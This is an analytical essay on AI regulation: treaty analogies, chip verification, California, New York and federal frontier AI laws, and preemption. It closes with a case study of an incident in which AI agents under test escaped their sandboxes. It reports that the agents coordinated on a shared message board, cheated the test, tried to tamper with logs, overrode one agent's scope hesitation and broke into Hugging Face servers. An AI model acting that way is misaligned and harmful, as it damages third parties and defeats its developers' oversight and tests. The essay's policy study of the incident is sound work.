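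*Chemical weapons.* The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by risk, and its inspectors can visit industrial plants, sometimes at another member's request. The draft AI treaty has a similar structure, with stricter rules for larger training runs. The convention also shows that governments can inspect an industry whose products have many peaceful uses without shutting it down. This partly answers Koonin, who stresses that chemical weapons themselves have few peaceful uses. However, nobody can yet identify a dangerous model as reliably as a chemist can identify a nerve agent in a sample. Some members have also violated the convention.

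The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and consumption of certain chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Production and consumption are much easier to measure and attribute to a country than changes in the thickness of the ozone layer. A limit on chips or training operations would have the same advantage over a ban on "dangerous AI". The protocol also provided money to help countries comply, restricted trade with those that did not, and allowed members to update the rules. AI negotiators could copy all three measures. But unlike a tonne of a given chemical, a given amount of computation becomes more dangerous as methods improve.

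Climate agreements show that being able to measure compliance does not ensure it. Governments can estimate emissions fairly well, but many have missed their targets because of the conflict between national and shared interests that Koonin describes. AI poses the same problem where its benefits are private and its risks are shared. Loss of control may be different, since a state that lost control of its own system would probably be among the first victims. That would give it a selfish reason to be careful, but only if its leaders believed the danger was real and didn't expect a rival to race ahead anyway.

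The first three cases support Barnett's claim that rivals can verify limits on physical things, while the climate case supports Koonin's claim that they may not want to. An AI agreement would need something countable, which for now can be chips, and leaders who feared the technology more than losing the race to develop it.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A successful trial of chip monitoring would be strong evidence for Barnett. The trial should take place in a working data centre with thousands of chips, where a team with skills and money comparable to a state's would try to hide forbidden training runs among ordinary work. Inspectors would report how many hidden runs they caught and how many permitted jobs they wrongly flagged. Good results would show that Koonin is wrong about known data centres, but they would not be evidence about secret ones.

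Governments could look for evidence of secret data centres by comparing the number of chips factories had made with the number they could locate or confirm had been destroyed. If only a few hundred were missing, Barnett's regime could still work for capabilities that need many thousands of chips. If tens of thousands were missing, the regime would already be in serious trouble.

The strongest evidence for Koonin's view would be the discovery of a dangerous model trained on untracked hardware. A harmless demonstration would be nearly as informative, and governments would prefer not to wait for a dangerous model. If researchers trained a model close to the frontier on many small clusters connected by the ordinary internet, compute thresholds would become much harder to enforce. Failure to find a secret model would be weaker evidence for Barnett's view, because its owner might have hidden it.

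Better measurements of efficiency would show how long a threshold could last. Researchers could train a new model every year with the same amount of computation, such as 10^22 operations, and test how much more capable it was than the previous one. If the gains were small, a treaty might remain useful for many years. If a small model approached the abilities that had worried governments in a large one, they would need to lower the threshold soon, and eventually it would be too low to enforce.

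If the United States and China admitted each other's inspectors to even one large data centre, it would show that verification was politically possible. It would be only modest evidence that they would comply with a strict agreement, because a country can open one data centre to inspectors without giving up much and still have reasons to hide another.

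## Whether laws on present harms lead to laws on later ones

A government that wanted to count chips or inspect data centres would need a statute, an agency and trained staff. Most AI laws so far don't provide for this, because they deal with matters such as deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children. These laws might make it easier or harder to regulate advanced AI later, and by December 2026 there is enough evidence to start checking which.

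### Three hypotheses

The *foundation hypothesis* is that laws on near-term problems create agencies, expertise and definitions that later laws can use. Tokson and colleagues hope this will happen. If it does, laws on frontier developers should appear mostly where legislators have already regulated present uses of AI, and the same officials should enforce both kinds of law.

According to the *hardening hypothesis*, early laws make the wrong rules hard to change. Dickinson and Frazier expect companies to defend a law once they have paid to comply with it. They also expect legislators to copy old definitions and thresholds into new laws, and to keep them even when later evidence counts against them.

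According to the *crowding-out hypothesis*, near-term laws use up political attention, which Leicht regards as scarce. Legislators who have just passed a chatbot law may feel that they have dealt with AI. If the hypothesis is right, bills on catastrophic risk should stall in the places and years where other AI bills do well.

More than one of these could be true. For example, a state might give a competent agency a badly chosen threshold and then lose interest in the subject.

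### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky. He then convened a group of experts on frontier AI, and the legislature passed a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

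SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The law omits the earlier requirements that developers hire auditors and be able to shut a model down.

New York's RAISE Act began stricter than California's law and ended close to it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the technology industry pressed for changes, and that the version Governor Kathy Hochul approved in December 2025 required less of developers than the one legislators had passed that summer. Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for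 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval depended on the legislature passing agreed amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeal the original article and replace it with a new one. Much of the new wording came from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

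Published accounts disagree about when New York's RAISE Act takes effect. Koonin treats it as having taken effect in 2026, and Palfreyman (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*, also gives a 2026 date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before Hochul signed the amendments, gives 1 July 2027. The amending bill sets the date at 1 January 2027, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, and Davis Wright Tremaine gives the same date. The Act therefore does not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

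New York did keep some of its own provisions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers will pay the office's costs. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, from 2028 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents that includes any changes it recommends to the law. This resembles the retrospective review that Dickinson and Frazier want, although legislators are free to ignore the recommendations.

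### Illinois and Congress

Illinois added an audit law, SB 315. In June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed it as awaiting the governor's signature. By late July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed it among the state laws that a new federal bill was meant to displace.

That federal bill began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that, according to analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, the draft's rules for frontier developers appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft, and the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R.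 9925. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not passed |
| **Computation used in training** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
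| **Size of company for the main duties** | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, over three years |
| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Who receives the report** | Emergency services office | Office in the financial regulator | New Under Secretary of Commerce |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go well beyond disclosure. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following it. Existing developers would have one year after enactment to do both. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether their precautions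 were adequate.

The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. This would be very hard to apply, though it sounds reasonable. If a model will bring $5 billion in benefits and has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected loss at $10 million a life is $1 billion, and the model passes. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. No existing method can reliably distinguish those two probabilities for an accident that has never happened, so the result would depend a good deal on which verifier the developer hired.

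The bill's most important power is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. A developer that disobeyed could have to pay up to $10 million a day. Such orders would work like the if-then rule that Winter and Bullock suggest. They would also cover dangerous models that companies had never released, which Leicht fears product rules would miss.

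### What the frontier laws were built on

In this sequence, SB 53 reworked a failed frontier AI bill, New York copied SB 53, and Congress borrowed from the states. Each step drew on earlier legislation about frontier AI, so the sequence doesn't test the foundation hypothesis that laws on deepfakes or hiring helped lead to frontier AI laws.

The table gives little sign that laws on present harms led to laws on later ones. California sends incident reports to an office that deals with earthquakes and fires. New York chose the department that supervises banks and insurers, adopting part of the banking model that Koonin admires. The federal bill would create a new official. None of these bodies started out enforcing rules on present uses of AI.

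The sequence is still encouraging for anyone who favours starting with a light rule. After California and New York weakened their first attempts, later proposals became stricter. One in Illinois added audits, and then one in Congress added emergency orders. But Congress has not passed the last of these, which is the strictest.

Frightening incidents are a rival explanation. In a July statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, referred to an AI system's escape from a test environment "just this week." The June draft already contained many of the bill's rules, so the incident cannot explain where the bill came from, but it might explain some of the changes. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the deadline for incident reports fell from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours in the bill. However, New York had already settled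 on 72 hours, so the figure could have come from there.

The frontier laws fit the hardening hypothesis better. The laws of California and New York, a Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act all reuse the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order, even though more efficient methods have been making it less useful.

The federal bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, although lowering it is the correction that matters most. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold every two years to decide "whether an increase is warranted". If a model trained with 10^25 operations gained a dangerous ability, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which is odd when the threshold can only rise.

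Legislators have not copied everything from the states, though. The June draft set the threshold for its main duties at $500 million in yearly revenue, as the states had. By July, the bill had a much lower revenue threshold and also counted spending, so it could cover a laboratory with few customers but a lot of investors' money.

### Europe and Colorado change course

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, for instance in hiring and education. The first of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in effect from 27 July, moved them back 16 months to 2 December 2027, and moved the duties for some products to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready in time.

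Colorado went further with its 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature delayed the law, and then Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

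Whether the two episodes count as failures of near-term regulation or useful corrections depends partly on why the rules changed. The European delay looks more like a correction, since it would have been unreasonable to enforce duties that nobody had explained in enough detail. The same amending law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so legislators were not simply loosening the rules. A second delay at the end of 2027 would be much harder to defend.

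Colorado's case is more mixed. The state's AI task force had said in 2025 that the 2024 Act needed to define "consequential decisions" more specifically, which is a good reason to amend it. But a federal lawsuit gives a state a reason to retreat whether or not its law is good. Colorado also never enforced the Act, so it could not learn from doing so.

Neither case supports the hardening hypothesis as it stands, because the rules changed before most companies had to comply with them. The cases don't support the foundation hypothesis either, because an agency gains little experience from a law that never applies.

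Near-term rules can be harder to keep in place than laws on catastrophic risk, contrary to what some critics think. Colorado gave up much of its law on discrimination by AI within a year of California and New York passing laws on catastrophic risk. This is probably because a rule on hiring software affects every company that buys it, while a law on frontier AI affects a handful of developers, some of which already did much of what it requires.

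### What state legislators pay attention to

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that opposes many state AI laws, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Curl and Rozenshtein, who don't speak for the industry, give slightly higher figures. On either count, between 11 and 13 per cent of the bills became law.

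Totals like these don't show how many of the bills were about catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum names three states with frontier laws, and two of them, California and New York, first signed theirs in 2025. As a crude estimate, two of the 131 enacted laws, or about 1.5 per cent, were about catastrophic risk.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to advise their governments on AI, and that 18 of these had published reports. They recorded which risks each report mentioned and compared the results with a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents.

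| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 16% | 41% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| Competitive dynamics | 5% | 19% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

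With 18 reports, 5 per cent means one report and 16 per cent means three. (The article's text gives 13 per cent for weapons and mass harm, but no whole number of reports matches that figure.) The lower five rows correspond roughly to the long-run problems, which the committees hardly discussed. They did consider economic change, since they mentioned inequality and jobs.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the research documents were included in the catalogue for listing many risks. The reports came from committees and were not bills, and they date from 2020 to 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Migineishvili and colleagues also gave a brief mention the same weight as a whole chapter.

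The crowding-out hypothesis predicts this neglect, but so do simpler explanations. A state without frontier developers, for example, may reasonably leave their regulation to other states. California and Illinois fit the hypothesis less well. Both are leaders in regulating present uses of AI, and their committees' reports are among the 18 that never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, yet both passed frontier laws. Attention to near-term harms did not stop them, though it may not have helped them either, since large, wealthy states with full-time legislators tend to pass more laws of every kind.

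Utah's HB 286 tried to deal with both kinds of problem. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran popular chatbots that minors could reach. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then wrote to a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and that the bill died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, later unseated a sitting senator of his own party in a primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Many things affect a primary, but defying the White House over AI evidently did not end his political career.

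The best evidence for crowding out comes from Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September eleven bills from the June draft, on subjects such as research, had cleared the House Science Committee, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. But none of the eleven had reached the House floor, so they had not displaced the frontier bill there. A different dispute seems to have taken up more of Congress's attention to AI.

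### Preemption

For more than a year, Congress and the White House have argued about whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as preemption. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025. Republican leaders then considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation.

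EPIC replies that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), also says the power ultimately lies with Congress. The administration has still had some effect without a new statute, since Colorado rewrote its law while the Justice Department was suing and Utah's bill died after a letter.

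The June draft in Congress would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. In the same article, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake".

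The July version was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, but let them keep their rules on users, deployers and the protection of minors. Congress would therefore have left near-term problems largely to the states and taken the long-run ones for itself, a split close to Koonin's between use rules and development rules. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

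On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, it would override California's 15-day limit, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. The July version would have blocked the 24-hour law too.

Comparing whole laws would be harder. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only from companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one but its coverage would be narrower, so someone would have to decide whether the law is "more protective", and developers would probably ask a court to do so.

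The industry objects that a federal floor would leave companies with the existing patchwork of state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, complains of state laws that make websites verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do so. His complaint is fair, but it concerns near-term rules, which the federal frontier bill would mostly leave alone. CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about growth.

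The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters more for the hypotheses than the three-year term that most people argued about. Each state in the sequence added something the previous one lacked, and Congress borrowed from the result. A ceiling would stop that process and fix one set of definitions for everyone just when they are most likely to be wrong. A floor would let states keep experimenting, at some cost to companies that operate in all of them.

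### The White House accord and the midterm elections

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

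The accord could help or hinder a law on frontier AI. Companies that have already hired auditors would have less reason to fight a statute requiring them. But a legislator who opposes the FRONTIER Act can now say that the industry has already dealt with the problem. A developer can also drop its promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The accord could crowd out frontier legislation more directly than a chatbot law would, because it covers the same subject as that legislation.

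Five weeks later, AI was an issue in the midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both from January 2027. They will also hold 30 governorships, six more than before.

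Anger about data centres is mostly about a present problem, their strain on electricity and water. Whether that anger spreads to long-run problems is a good test of crowding out, and early signs suggest it may spread. William Lawrence, a new representative from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House. If he carries California's approach to Washington, he will have done as a politician what the foundation hypothesis expects institutions to do.

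The election changed what Congress will consider more than what it can enact. Trump can still veto a bill, and 56 senators are four short of the number needed to end a filibuster. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January. Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead with it without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion on 1 December at which Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, though Schruers expected some movement.

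States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more states and gained the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those offices could matter even if Congress acts, because the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general help enforce it.

### Laws passed and conduct changed

A law can pass without changing what developers do. Of the frontier laws described here, only California's SB 53 has much of a record, and it covers less than a year. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so their publishing them now is weak evidence that the law works. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. The law may have made it harder for developers to weaken their promises unnoticed, but it did not stop them from weakening them.

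The effects of near-term laws are sometimes easier to see, as with Bluesky's departure from Mississippi, though that was hardly the effect legislators wanted.

New York's deadline could provide a better test of frontier laws. From 1 January 2027, developers that now have 15 days to report an incident in California will have 72 hours in New York. If they typically take ten days before that date and three days after it, New York's law is the likely cause. Researchers would need a fair number of incidents to be sure, and would have to check that companies had not started playing down incidents to avoid reporting them. Even a clear result would only show whether the law sped up reporting. To learn whether a law makes AI safer, researchers would need cases in which a developer delayed or changed a model because an auditor or official found a fault that the company would otherwise have ignored.

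The three hypotheses need other evidence. To test crowding out, researchers could sort several years of bills by subject and see whether frontier bills advance less often in a state after it passes a chatbot law. Comparing a state with its own past would avoid mistaking the habits of large, wealthy states for an effect of their earlier laws. The foundation hypothesis would gain support if officials recruited to enforce rules on chatbots or hiring later brought the first cases against frontier developers. New York's office may recommend changes to the RAISE Act in its first report in 2028. If it advises legislators to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations and they keep it, Dickinson and Frazier will have a good example of hardening.

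## Which problems regulation can reach

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline should work reasonably well. Only a few companies train frontier models, they can find out what happens inside their own systems, they want to do business in New York, and the state gains nothing from a late report. A government that wanted to stop other governments from racing would have almost none of these advantages.

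The contrast suggests a general test, which is a synthesis of arguments from both sides and not any one writer's proposal. Regulation reaches a problem to the extent that:

1. there is an identifiable party to bind,
2. inspectors can observe that party's conduct before the harm occurs,
3. the party cannot easily leave the jurisdiction, and
4. the government has a lasting reason to enforce the rule.

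Koonin's doubts about AI rules mostly concern the second and third conditions, while Tabarrok's doubts, like those of Kulveit and colleagues, concern the fourth. A rule needs all four conditions at once, so its success usually depends on the weakest one. For example, an inspector who can see everything inside a data centre achieves little if the owner can move the work abroad next month.

A problem can pass the test and still be regulated badly. Hiring software passes easily, for example, but a regulator has to choose among 21 definitions of fairness. Passing the test also does not show that regulation would do more good than liability or public spending.

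### Eight problems

The verdicts below are judgements, and a reader who knows more about one of the problems could reasonably change an entry.

| Problem | Party to bind | Conduct visible beforehand | Hard to leave | Lasting reason to enforce | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users of chatbots | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | High |
| Misuse of closed models | Yes, the developer | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Fairly high |
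| Misuse of open-weight models | Only before release | Hardly | No | Yes | Low |
| Unauthorised acts by AI agents inside a developer's own tests | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, for now | Fairly high |
| Races between companies | Yes | Partly | Foreign rivals are already outside | Mixed | Moderate |
| Races between states | Yes, but nobody above them | Partly | No jurisdiction to leave | No | Low |
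| Concentration of power | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Only if someone else is gaining the power | Moderate for companies, low for governments |
| Gradual disempowerment | No single party | The steps, but not the harm | Partly | Weakening | Low |

A chatbot company that wants young users in California has to follow the state's rules, though a small company may leave the market instead, as the social network Bluesky did in Mississippi. Inspectors can test a chatbot before it harms a child, and parents will keep caring whether that testing happens. The state's new chatbot law, signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits and annual risk assessments, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

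People use a closed model through the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests and suspend accounts. A regulator can hire testers to check whether the developer does so. Regulation reaches a little less far here than with chatbots because an attacker can break a plan into questions that each look innocent, and a security engineer may ask the same questions for good reasons.

A rule can bind the publisher of an open-weight model only before release, and only if the publisher is within the regulator's reach. After release, anyone can run the model in private. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects persistent attacks from open models, many of them Chinese and only months behind the best closed models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI sells closed models, so he has a commercial reason to stress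 the danger, but the lag he describes is close to the other estimates.

Rules on something other than the model may reach further. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators consider the whole "risk chain" behind a harm. For example, a company that makes DNA to order meets all four conditions fairly well, even if the person who used an open model to design the sequence meets none.

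When companies race each other, inspectors can see a training run or a release, but they can't easily tell whether a company stopped testing because it had finished or because a rival was about to launch. A national law can at least bind every domestic competitor. Companies' promises have not held up well. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But governments have mixed motives too, because they want their companies both to be careful and to beat foreign ones.

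Races between states to develop AI are mainly a problem for diplomacy, because nobody can force an unwilling government to hold back. Regulation only helps each state keep its side of an agreement.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to regulate because no single employer or office causes it, and because governments may care less about stopping it as they come to need people less. Some parts of the problem are easier to regulate. For example, a rule requiring human judges in criminal trials applies to a known set of courts, and anyone can check who signed the verdict.

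The two remaining problems need more detail, because the verdict on each depends on who is doing what.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

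OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, so that it could measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

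The trouble began during training in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had found a way through the service to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response still did not know about the message board, although some of their staff had identified one the week before.

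The agents had built a new board by 8 July. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them together with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already cheated to get an answer they could submit, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

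METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 of them joined the attack.

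*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reprinted by beSpacific, supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but much less of its account of the company's own conduct. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, which came after the decision to let the run continue.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, whose own alarm came on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and announced its role on 21 July.

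### Who could have been bound, and by what

No person ordered the attack. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A law cannot fine an agent, so it has to apply to a person or a company. Regulators could require Hugging Face to secure its servers, or require the maker of the package service to look for flaws, but neither company knew about the test. OpenAI chose the tasks, switched off the safeguards and could stop the run, so it is the obvious party to regulate.

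California's SB 53 already bound OpenAI to some extent. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, which must cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Legislators had therefore foreseen the general problem. But according to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, and leaves them to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

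A developer that writes its own rule can also argue about what the rule means. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

The duty to report incidents under SB 53 did not help either. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers stolen models and loss of control, but only if someone is hurt. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

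One more category makes the official's answer less certain. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which KQED takes to cover OpenAI's test. But ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on flawed programs, not deception of OpenAI, and METR and Redwood found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI answers that the agents were trying to fool the automated grader and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool people. California accepted the narrower reading of the reporting requirement, though a stricter regulator might have demanded a report.

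Criminal law is also a poor fit. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same attack, people would call it espionage and probably a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That statute punishes intentional intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended one. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, but only after the damage had been done.

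### What a rule could have required beforehand

An inspector would not have had to predict what the agents would do. It would have been enough to check how OpenAI ran its tests, which is much easier to observe. Four requirements might have made a difference:

| Requirement | When it would have mattered | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dangerous tests from any service that can reach the internet | Before the tests began | The agents would have needed another way out |
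| Report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours | By 30 June, for the activity found on 27 June | The state learns of it 11 days before the main intrusion |
| Stop a test after an escape until someone outside the team approves a restart | 27 June | The run ends two weeks before the main intrusion |
| Monitor the written reasoning of agents in tests without safeguards | About 10 July | Security staff get a warning more than a day before the intrusion |

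Under California's 15-day limit, rather than a 72-hour one, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. Even a prompt report would have helped only if someone in the state office understood it and could demand a change. The rule on stopping tests looks stronger because it doesn't depend on a regulator reacting in time.

The estimate for monitoring comes from OpenAI, which already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That system dates from after the attack, so an earlier version might have done worse. Still, part of the cause was that OpenAI had a useful safeguard and did not apply it, and inspectors are good at finding that kind of fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)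 also concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The four requirements are ordinary precautions for dangerous experiments, and a legislature could have adopted them without knowing how an escape would happen. It is easy to write such a list after the event, and Cochrane could point out that no legislator in 2024 was worrying about message boards in a package service, but none of the requirements mentions message boards.

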